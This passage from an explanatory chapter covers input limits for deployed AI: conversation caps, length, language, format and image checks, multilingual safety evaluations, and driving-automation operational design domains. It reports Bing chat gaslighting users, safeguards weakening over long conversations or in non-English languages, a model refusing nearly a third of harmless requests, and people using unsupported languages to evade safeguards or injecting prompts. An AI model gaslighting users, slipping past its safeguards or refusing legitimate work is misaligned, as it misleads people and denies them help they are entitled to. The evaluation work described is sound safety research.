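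Microsoft had tried a much blunter limit in February 2023, soon after it gave early users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users were sharing conversations that contained "everything from gaslighting to accidental racism", according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. In a post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the history.

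Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures do not show what share of conversations a five-turn cap would interrupt. If replies count as messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, and the post does not give the number of conversations that lasted between six and 25 turns. It also gives no error rates by conversation length, so outsiders cannot work out how much the cap helped.

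Five days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it would later allow 100 per day. It kept raising them, reaching 30 turns per session and 300 per day by June 2023. The original cap worked as an emergency measure. An operator can introduce such a cap in a day without retraining the model, then loosen it as the model improves.

OpenAI reported a similar weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), saying that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

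A five-turn cap would stop a conversation before it reached that point, but it would also delete the person's earlier statement. A later request that looked ordinary by itself would then get an ordinary answer, even if it would have worried anyone who had read the previous session. Losing the history is mostly a nuisance with a search engine, but here it removes information needed to answer safely.

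OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes that preserve this information. A specially trained model writes *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs that build up within a conversation.

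OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, the model's performance at giving the intended safe response improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, most responses would still not be safe. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

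These gains are a good reason to carry context forward where earlier messages change what a safe answer is. A deployer without OpenAI's resources may still need a cap, and should then test single messages and long conversations separately, because the results can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does this for harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

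### Choosing a cap

Suppose the support company sorts its requests into four bands by length and measures the chatbot's error rate in each. The figures are invented, but it is plausible that only a few requests are long and that the error rate among them is high.

| Length in tokens | Share of requests | Error rate | Errors per 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | 80% | 3% | 2.4 |
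| 1,000–10,000 | 15% | 6% | 0.9 |
| 10,000–50,000 | 4% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Over 50,000 | 1% | 30% | 0.3 |
| All requests | 100% | 4.2% | 4.2 |

With a cap at 10,000 tokens, the company rejects the top two bands, or 5% of requests. The chatbot makes 3.3 errors on the 95 requests that remain, an error rate of about 3.5%. The other possible caps give these results:

| Cap in tokens | Requests rejected | Errors avoided per 100 requests | Correct answers lost per 100 requests | Error rate on accepted requests |
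| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.8 | 18.2 | 3.0% |

None of the length caps brings the error rate below 3%, because more than half the errors occur in the shortest band. Long requests have the highest error rate, but there are too few of them to account for most of the errors.

The best cap depends on what errors and rejections cost. Suppose a member of staff can handle a rejected request for $5, and a wrong answer costs the company $50 on average. In the 10,000–50,000 token band, where 15% of answers are wrong, errors cost an average of $7.50 per request, so it is cheaper to reject. In the band below, the expected cost is $3, so the chatbot should answer. The best cap is therefore 10,000 tokens. If a wrong answer cost only $30, errors in the 10,000–50,000 band would cost an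 average of $4.50 per request, and the company should raise the cap to 50,000 tokens.

The error rates for long requests are also the least certain. If the company tests 1,000 requests in the same proportions as its traffic, only ten come from the top band. Three errors in those ten would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Testing 250 requests from each band would take the same effort, and an observed error rate of 30% would then have a narrower range of about 24% to 36%.

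### Splitting documents to fit

The calculation assumes that rejected requests go to a member of staff. Some customers will instead split their document and resubmit it in pieces. The chatbot's 3% error rate on short requests does not apply to those pieces, because the company measured it on questions that were short to begin with. A piece of a long contract may refer to definitions or schedules in another piece. For example, a clause on page 12 might allow cancellation "subject to Schedule 4", when the notice period is in that schedule on page 180.

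Errors also add up across pieces. Suppose a customer divides a contract into ten parts and asks whether each one permits early cancellation. If the chatbot has an independent 3% chance of being wrong about each part, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. That is almost as high as the 30% for the whole document, but the guard's log now contains ten short requests that all passed.

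This can cancel the benefit of the cap. Of every 100 customers, the 10,000-token cap rejects five. If two of those split their documents and 40% of such attempts produce a wrong answer, they add 0.8 errors to the 3.3 among the accepted requests. The chatbot then gives 4.1 wrong answers to 97 customers, or 4.2%, the same rate as without a cap, and three customers still wait for a human.

Customers who trim a document instead of splitting it risk cutting out the answer. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured this with BABILong, a test that scatters short facts through books. When he kept only the first and last eighths of each input, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The relevant facts remained in fewer than 1% of the shortened texts. When he removed the same amount but kept every relevant fact, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95, and two smaller models did better than they had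 with the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, rose from 0.33 to 0.43.

Shortening an input is therefore often harmless or even helpful if the relevant parts stay in. Arjmandi could identify those parts from the dataset's structure, but a customer asking what a contract says usually can't. For some questions, such as how many times the contract mentions a fee, the whole contract is relevant.

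If the customer pastes all ten parts into one conversation, the model still processes the whole contract. A guard that measures only the latest message will miss this. To enforce the cap, the guard has to count the entire history, the system's instructions and any documents the software adds.

The company could also let customers submit long documents but limit how much of them the model processes at once. Belcak and colleagues tried this on seven sets of long-document tasks. They stored each document as a file and gave the model tools to search it and open passages. If the conversation still grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from it in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points compared with when it received the full text, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. In most runs, the model didn't need a summary.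 Some of the improvement probably came from the tools, since a model that can run a search command can more easily find planted facts. Even so, the results are strong evidence that many questions about long documents do not require a long context.

The summaries can also lose details. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model that has to remember a growing series of coin tosses in a summary of fixed length, and must eventually lose some of the results. They suggest keeping the full record in a file that the model can search. OpenAI has built something similar into Codex, its coding tool, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session for details that the notes left out. If the support company adopted such a system, it would have to test the search as well as the model, because a search that missed Schedule 4 would leave the customer with the same wrong notice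 period as a badly split contract.

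## Limiting language, format and type of media

A program can count tokens exactly, but it has to estimate a text's language, usually with a second machine-learning model that makes its own mistakes. It can also check format and media type exactly, but these checks mostly establish that the software can open an input, and a model can still misread a page that opens correctly.

### Quality across languages

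Language models learn far more from English than from most other languages, because the web holds far more English text. The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, adds to the imbalance. Developers build it by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so common English words usually become single tokens. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Tamil character takes three. A tokeniser that learned few Tamil sequences may therefore need several tokens for a short Tamil word.

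The same token limit can be stricter for one language than for another. Suppose a tokeniser uses 1.3 tokens per English word and 5 per Tamil word. A limit of 10,000 tokens then allows about 7,700 words of English but only 2,000 of Tamil.

The strongest recent models often do only slightly worse in *low-resource* languages, which have little text to train on, than in English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, compares the two. In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in the low-resource languages. In science, it scored 86.5 and 86.1. Its reading comprehension score fell more, from 87.9 to 81.7. Small open-weight models did much worse. In translation for low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B had an error score of 14.8 and Qwen2.5 7B had 17.6, compared with 3.5 for the best models. Both small models date from 2024, so their age and size probably explain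 much of the difference.

Averages can hide a few languages that a model handles badly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores on a general-knowledge exam, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. In an earlier version of the page, the results for five models were 92–97% in Hindi, 78–91% in Swahili and 53–80% in Yoruba. The current version covers 42 languages and includes Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic still advises customers to test the languages they need.

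The gap between English and other languages is wider on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) in English and ten other languages. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once on 82.7% of tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 68.4% and 58.5%. Opus 4.7's gap was 14 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed, so outside English it could often do a task but not reliably. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to customers, who usually ask once. Faulty translations of the tasks may account for part of the gap.

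### Safety behaviour across languages

Safety training covers even fewer languages than general training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, states that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few languages with plenty of data. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

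*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how public institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10–15% of English. The models did worst at resisting attempts to override their instructions, where acceptable answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili fell to around 50% for at least one model. On privacy, though, English scored 8 points below the highest-scoring other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

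Some answers were incoherent, mostly in languages with less training text. When asked in Telugu about a man living in Yokohama, a model produced garbled Telugu, then switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon lives. The institutes ran most tests only once, and both models are now old, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

The institutes also compared their reviewers' grades with a language model's grades for the same answers. The grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A company that wants to add Telugu to its tested languages therefore needs people who can read Telugu, at least to check the automatic grading.

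A later joint test of agents found similar results. Safeguards were marginally stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For some models and risks there was no appreciable difference between languages, and for others safeguards were weaker in English.

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model at a particular randomness setting, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English. Those 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, so they represent far fewer separate models. Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding of the requests seems unlikely to explain the difference,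 since a check found it in only 2.2% of responses. Answers to the same request varied more in low-resource languages, so a single test run is less informative in those languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared open-weight models on 200 harmful requests in English and versions of them in up to 60 languages. It also measured how often each model refused harmless requests.

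| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers in 200 attempts in English, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Testing only in English would have missed the 13.7% rate of unsafe answers outside English. For Llama 3.3, an English-only guard would admit only the language in which the model did worst. The refusal figures are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

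These results support basing language limits on the operator's own tests, rather than on the assumption that English is always the safe choice. Some people also use unsupported languages or formats to evade safeguards, so limiting both has some value for security.

### How a program identifies a language

Most language identifiers use short sequences of letters, such as "th" and "ing", which are common in English, or "sch", which is common in German. The identifier learns these frequencies from labelled text and gives a probability to each language it was trained on. The guard then checks whether the most likely language is on its list of permitted ones.

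Language identification works very well on clean sentences and much less well on text that people type. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight identifiers in *DIVERS-Bench* using the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if an identifier finds every sentence in a language and gives no other sentence that label. One of the best, GlotLID, scored 93.3 on professionally translated sentences and 71.8 on tweets. An older, simpler program, LangID, did best on the tweets with 77.4, but scored only 30.0 on the translated sentences, many of which were in languages it does not cover. A company should therefore choose an identifier by testing it on its own customers' messages.

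Text that mixes languages is even harder to identify. Most identifiers learn to pick one language per text, and when Ojo and colleagues took the two most likely languages for each mixed sentence, the identifiers hardly ever got both right. For English mixed with Tamil, each of the five systems with published results got both right in less than 0.2% of sentences. They usually identified one of the two languages about half the time, and were biased towards dominant languages such as English. An English-only guard would probably let through some customers who mix Tamil and English and block others.

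People also write their language in another alphabet, often because of their keyboard. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) converted Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian sentences from Cyrillic to Latin letters. Three of four language identifiers were almost perfect on the originals but scored zero on the converted sentences. The fourth recognised some of the converted Russian and Bulgarian. Leaving out accents lowered scores much less, and most scores for Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese stayed above 0.80 out of 1.

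Some short sentences have no single correct language label. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. The identifier OpenLID labelled sentences like this Czech 91% of the time, while FastText labelled them Slovak 62% of the time. *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text, treats multiple valid labels as a problem inherent in the task. If a guard permits Czech but not Slovak, whether it accepts such a sentence depends on which identifier it uses.

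Even a low error rate can produce many wrong rejections when nearly all customers write in a permitted language. Suppose the support company receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are not in English. If the language identifier recognises 90% of those 200, it correctly rejects 180 messages. If it also mislabels 2% of the 9,800 English messages, it wrongly rejects another 196, so more than half of the rejected messages are in English.

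Very short messages probably cause many of these mistakes. "OK thanks" contains too little text for a language identifier to classify reliably, and an order number has no language. The company could run the identifier on the whole conversation instead of the latest message, and reject a message only when the identifier's confidence is high. Both changes would let through more messages in other languages.

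Even with a perfect language identifier, checking only the customer's message can let untested languages through. A customer can write in English and ask for a reply in Tamil, and the model will then produce text in a language the company has never tested. To prevent this, the guard needs to check the output as well, or the company needs to restrict the reply language. Checking only the message will also miss a Tamil attachment sent with an English question.

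### Refusing or translating

The company could translate a Tamil message into English instead of rejecting it, let the chatbot answer, and translate the answer back. The model then works in the language the company tested, and any filters designed only for English can check both the question and the answer.

Translation also introduces errors. If the chatbot is wrong 4.2% of the time in English, and translation distorts 5% of questions and 5% of answers, the customer gets a wrong or distorted answer 1 − 0.958 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 13.5% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. If the chatbot's error rate in Tamil is 10%, letting it answer directly would be better. Translation would be better only if each translation step had an error rate below about 3%.

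Translation is also weakest in the languages where an operator is most likely to need it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which models translated texts through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 90 for quality in languages with a moderate or large amount of training text, but 75.4 in low-resource African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Errors build up over several translations, so a single translation would be more accurate. But a model that translates a language well can often answer in it directly, so translation makes most sense when the chatbot runs on a smaller model than the translator, or when its filters work only in English.

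Rejecting undocumented languages and translating them can both cause problems for Cantonese speakers. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but the institutes behind the joint test found only one open-weight model whose documentation explicitly lists it as supported. A guard that followed the documentation would therefore turn these speakers away almost everywhere. When the institutes' translators used Microsoft's Bing translator to prepare Cantonese test questions, the output often included Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. Despite the missing documentation, both tested models behaved reasonably safely in Cantonese, and their unacceptable answers were no more frequent than in English. However, the test covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, and in other research, general performance in Cantonese was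 about 20% below English.

Refusing input in unsupported languages mainly hurts people who speak no supported language. A bilingual customer who gets an error message can rephrase the question in English, with some annoyance. Someone who speaks only Tamil may not be able to read the message, and a transfer to an English-speaking agent will not help much either. Before counting a human agent as a fallback, the company should check that the agent speaks the customer's language.

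An operator can set different policies for different languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests evaluating languages in tiers, with thorough tests for priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little data. A chatbot could similarly answer freely in languages the operator has tested thoroughly, give only general information in those with basic tests, and refer all other requests to a translator or a speaker of the language.

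### Chat templates and character codes

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for running them, explains in *Chat templates* that a model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens and continues it. A *chat template* is the rule that turns the separate messages into that sequence. It adds *reserved tokens*, which mark things like the start of the prompt, the sender of each message and the end of a turn. The developer trains the model on one particular template.

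Programmers can easily get the details of a template wrong. For example, Meta lists Llama 4's role for the results of software tools as "tool" but writes it as "ipython" in the template itself. In *why prompt templates matter*, Raschka describes another common mistake. If a program first turns the conversation into text and then converts the text to tokens, the conversion to tokens can add a second start marker. The model then receives a sequence unlike those in training, although a person reading the prompt would see almost no difference.

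Using the wrong format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023). Newer models may tolerate more variation, and the right template does not always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports tests of six models on 10,000 mathematics problems. One wording worked best on most of the models, and adding the model's chat template to it lowered accuracy. Qwen3-32B did best with a different wording inside its template.

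A company can check its template exactly by running a few sample conversations through both its own software and the developer's reference code, then comparing the resulting tokens one by one. It needs to do this before launch and after each update, but not for every message. Companies that use a model through a provider's online service can usually skip the check, because the provider applies the template.

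Character encoding errors are hard to detect because damaged text can still be valid. If a program reads UTF-8 text as an older Western European encoding, "café" becomes "cafÃ©". Every character is legal, so a check for valid text will accept it. Some older Tamil documents use codes designed for a particular font, and without that font the text looks like random Latin letters. A language identifier might label such a document as almost any language that uses the Latin alphabet.

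### Protecting the software or keeping inputs familiar

Many existing input checks are unrelated to a model's training data. AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* recommends lists of permitted and blocked content, character and token limits, and limits on how often a customer can send requests. Its purpose is to reduce *prompt injection*, in which text in the input changes the model's instructions. These checks are worthwhile, but passing them is not evidence that the model will answer well.

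| Check | Protects the software | Keeps inputs familiar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file opens and is under 10 MB | Yes | No |
| User text cannot act as a reserved token | Yes | Partly, since the template stays intact |
| The data match a *schema*, a list of required fields and their types | Yes | Partly, since the layout stays the same |
| The text is in a language the company has tested | No | Yes |

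Even a strict schema can leave an input ambiguous. If it requires a cancellation date in the form 03/04/2026, a customer who enters that date could mean 3 April or March 4.

A company might cap messages at 10,000 tokens to keep its servers from overloading or because it hasn't tested the model on longer ones, and the code can look the same either way. An engineer with faster servers could safely raise a cap meant to prevent overloading, but would need to run new tests before raising one set for lack of testing. If nobody has recorded the reason for the cap, the engineer may well skip those tests.

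### How much layout alone changes the answers

Changes to a prompt that a person would hardly notice can greatly affect a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a multiple-choice exam with some solved examples before each question. They changed only the character that separated the examples, trying 30 in all. For three small open-weight models, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

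Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five *wrappers*, which are sets of instructions about how to lay out the answer. The index is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy:

FSI = max A(f) − min A(f)

Here A(f) is the accuracy with wrapper f. Averaged over seven tests, the index was 0.02 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.76 for Phi-4. Phi-4's low scores came mostly from answers that the grading program could not read. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 started 85% of its answers with a formatting mark that the instructions ruled out, and its accuracy was 0.7%.

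Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to changes in the prompt comes from how the answers are graded. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt and graded many of the answers twice, once with rigid rules and once with a language model that judged the meaning. On one science exam, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rigid rules ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model grading, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

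Their conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers still changed. Human reviewers found that 73% of the questions were answered correctly in all 12 versions or incorrectly in all 12, so the wording made a difference at least once for the other 27%. A stable average does not help a customer whose wording produces a wrong answer. Unreadable output is also a failure if another program has to use it. A person would understand Phi-4's answer despite the extra mark, but a billing system might reject it.

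All the models in those three experiments are now old. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on facts about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. Each model received the same facts as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists). Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every layout. Large differences appeared only in longer inputs.

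| Model and nominal length in tokens | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |

Sonnet 5 did worst with plain text at one input length and best with it at the next. Each figure comes from 20 questions that Eliav asked three times, so small differences mean little, but a gap of nearly 50 points for Haiku 4.5 is hard to dismiss as chance. Users could at least see many of the failures, because three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers on the longest Markdown input were statements that it lacked the information.

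Layout also affects whether an input fits a length limit. The facts in the Haiku row take about 94,000 tokens as plain text and 128,000 as a table, by one common tokeniser's count. A cap of 100,000 tokens would accept the plain text, on which Haiku 4.5 got 38% of the answers right, and reject the table, on which it got 87%.

The company has little reason to reject short messages to a current model because of an unusual layout. It can convert long documents to the one layout it has tested, usually without inconveniencing customers. The conversion also needs testing, because a program that flattens a table can separate a fee from the service it applies to.

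### Images that pass every check

A guard can easily limit the number of images, their file type and their size in pixels. Each limit affects how much data the model receives. Under Llama 4's limit of five images, a customer could send only five pages of a 200-page scan at a time.

Resolution matters because a model may process a large image in pieces. According to Meta, Llama 4 divides each large picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a copy of the whole picture shrunk to fit one tile. If the picture is a scanned A4 page, a lower-case letter in ordinary print is only about two pixels tall in that copy. The model therefore has to read the text from the tiles, whose edges may cut through a sentence or a number.

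An unreadable page can still meet a minimum resolution, because software can enlarge a blurred photograph to any number of pixels without adding detail. File type is even less informative, since a PDF may contain text that a program can extract directly or only photographs of pages.

The language of text inside an image is the hardest of these properties to check. The guard must extract the text with character-recognition software, then pass it to a language identifier, and either step can fail. Software set up for English may turn a Tamil page into meaningless Latin letters. A company using a model like Llama 4, which supports only English for images, might do better to ask customers which language their document is in.

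Suppose the company has solved all these problems and tested its chatbot on hundreds of contract pages, some from phone cameras and some from its office's greyscale scanner. A customer then scans a page on an old machine that turns every point either black or white. Thin strokes disappear, and the left side of an 8 breaks up, so the 8 looks like a 3. The contract requires 8 weeks' notice, but the chatbot tells the customer that 3 weeks are enough.

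The image and question pass every check. The image is a single JPEG of normal size, with enough pixels and English text, and the question is short. The answer, 3 weeks, is also a plausible notice period. This is covariate shift, because the correct answer is still 8 weeks and only the appearance of the page has changed, which rules about file type or resolution don't cover.

Restricting which scanners can be used might prevent errors on images from unfamiliar devices. A hospital that owns all its scanners could accept images only from the scanner models it has tested. A company whose support chatbot reads customers' scans can't control which devices they use, and image files often lack reliable information about the device that made them. The company could test the chatbot on pages from many more devices, or use a statistical detector that compares new images with the tested ones. For dates,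 fees and notice periods, it could also show customers the exact line the chatbot relied on and ask them to check it against the paper copy.

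## How driving automation limits its operating conditions

Companies that automate driving list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive, rather than the camera images it may process. They also give the car ways to check that those conditions hold. Similarly, a hospital that accepts images only from scanners it has tested is restricting where its images come from, as well as what the files look like.

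### The operational design domain

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes a vocabulary for driving automation called J3016. It defines an *operational design domain* (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can include the environment, the place, the time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Most ODDs set limits on road type, speed, weather, light and place. One car can have several ODDs because each automated function has its own. For example, a parking function might work only at walking pace in mapped garages.

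J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels, which differ in whether the driver or the system is responsible for keeping to the ODD. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD and alerts the driver to take over when it can't continue. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its ODD. From Level 3 upwards, the system itself should block activation outside its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits and could drive wherever a competent person could.

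### From a written limit to a safe stop

Suppose a company is automating a car for highway trips. It starts by writing down each limit and how the car will check it.

| Attribute | Limit | How the car checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road type | Divided highways without crossings | Map |
| Place | Two counties | Satellite positioning |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | No snow, no heavy rain | Rain sensor, cameras, forecasts |
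| Light | Daylight | Light sensor, clock |

Some limits depend on others. A car travelling at v metres per second, which brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of half a second, needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 3)

At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, the car needs about 155 metres to stop. If fog cuts the range of its sensors to 100 metres, it has to slow to roughly 50 mph. Separate limits of 65 mph and 100 metres would allow the car to drive at 65 mph when it can detect obstacles only 100 metres ahead, which is too close for it to stop in time. Llama 4's separate limits on languages and images had the same weakness.

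Next, the company tests the car in simulation, on closed tracks, and then on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel. The tests have to cover the permitted combinations of conditions, with extra tests near the limits, because the company learns little about how the car handles rain at dusk from a thousand hours in dry daylight. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads when it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

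The car has to keep measuring its operating conditions as it drives. Speed is easy to measure, but the depth of floodwater is much harder because a camera captures only the surface, which can look the same whether the water is 5 centimetres deep or 50.

The car also needs to detect early that it is about to leave its ODD. At 65 mph, it travels 290 metres if the driver takes ten seconds to resume control. A map can give that much warning of the end of a highway, but a sudden downpour may give none. The company can leave a margin by testing the car in heavier rain than it allows the car to drive in, so that the car is still in tested conditions while it responds.

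Finally, the car hands over to the driver or stops. J3016 uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. Stopping on the shoulder or beyond the next exit is usually safer than stopping in the middle lane. To get there, the car may have to drive some distance outside its ODD, so the company has to test that manoeuvre too.

### EASA's version for aircraft

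The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted these ideas in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and those for the learned component the ODD. For a system that finds the runway in camera images, the operational domain might be daytime approaches in good visibility. The component's ODD would express this in quantities that affect the image, such as distance, angle and brightness. The limits on position and angle in the runway experiment were a simple version of such an ODD.

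EASA's definition covers how often values occur as well as their range, and it allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. Under the guidance, developers should also monitor whether inputs stay within the limits, in both range and distribution, and alert users when they don't.

A system's accuracy can fall even when every input stays within the permitted range, because the mix of inputs can change. Suppose a runway finder is permitted to operate in clear air, where it is right on 99.9% of approaches, and in light haze, where it is right on 90%. If 1% of approaches are hazy, it is right 99.8% of the time. In a season when half are hazy, that falls to about 95%. A support chatbot could get worse in the same way if customers started asking more of the difficult questions it already accepts. A guard that checks one message at a time can't detect this, but the company could compare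 each week's mix of requests with the mix in its tests.

### The Williston crash

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary crossings, but drivers could still use Autopilot there.

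The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue regulations, concluded in 2017 that the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention had caused the crash. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting the driver use the automation in ways the company had warned against.

The NTSB then recommended that six manufacturers enforce such limits in the system itself (recommendation H-17-41). NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* summarises H-17-41 as calling for a safeguard that stops drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. In H-17-38, the NTSB asked federal agencies to verify that manufacturers had built this safeguard. In February 2020 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that five of the six manufacturers had replied favourably and that Tesla had not replied.

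The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), turned down the request for verification. In a letter to Sumwalt, NHTSA (2020) called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and said it was unlikely to change the available technology. It pointed out that operating conditions have many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, light and traffic. Systems also vary greatly, and manufacturers can change them after sale with software updates. US law requires safety standards to be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that it could write one to fit every system on the market.

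The letter also describes how a safeguard can obstruct testing. If a system works only on mapped roads, testers can't safely try out its other limits on a test track. NHTSA also considered the limits less important at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to stay attentive and manage the conditions.

These are good reasons to doubt that one test could verify every limit on every car, but they don't justify leaving drivers to enforce all the limits. A check on road type alone would have ruled out Autopilot at Williston, and a car with satellite positioning and a map can usually make that check. Relying on drivers to stay attentive is also risky, since the NTSB describes people as poor monitors of automation.

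In the same letter, NHTSA wrote that it had not found that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. It opened one in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The update added warnings and checks on the driver, including extra ones outside limited-access highways, but it did not block the steering function outright on other roads.

At least part of H-17-41 is probably still open. The NTSB's page lists a closing date of September 15, 2024 beside both H-17-41 and H-17-43, but the date seems to apply only to H-17-43, which asked industry associations to tell their members about the safeguards.

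### Waymo's floods

Waymo's taxis have no driver who could ignore a warning, so the company has to enforce every limit itself. Its ODD also needs official approval in California. In November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded ODD that added areas including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission.

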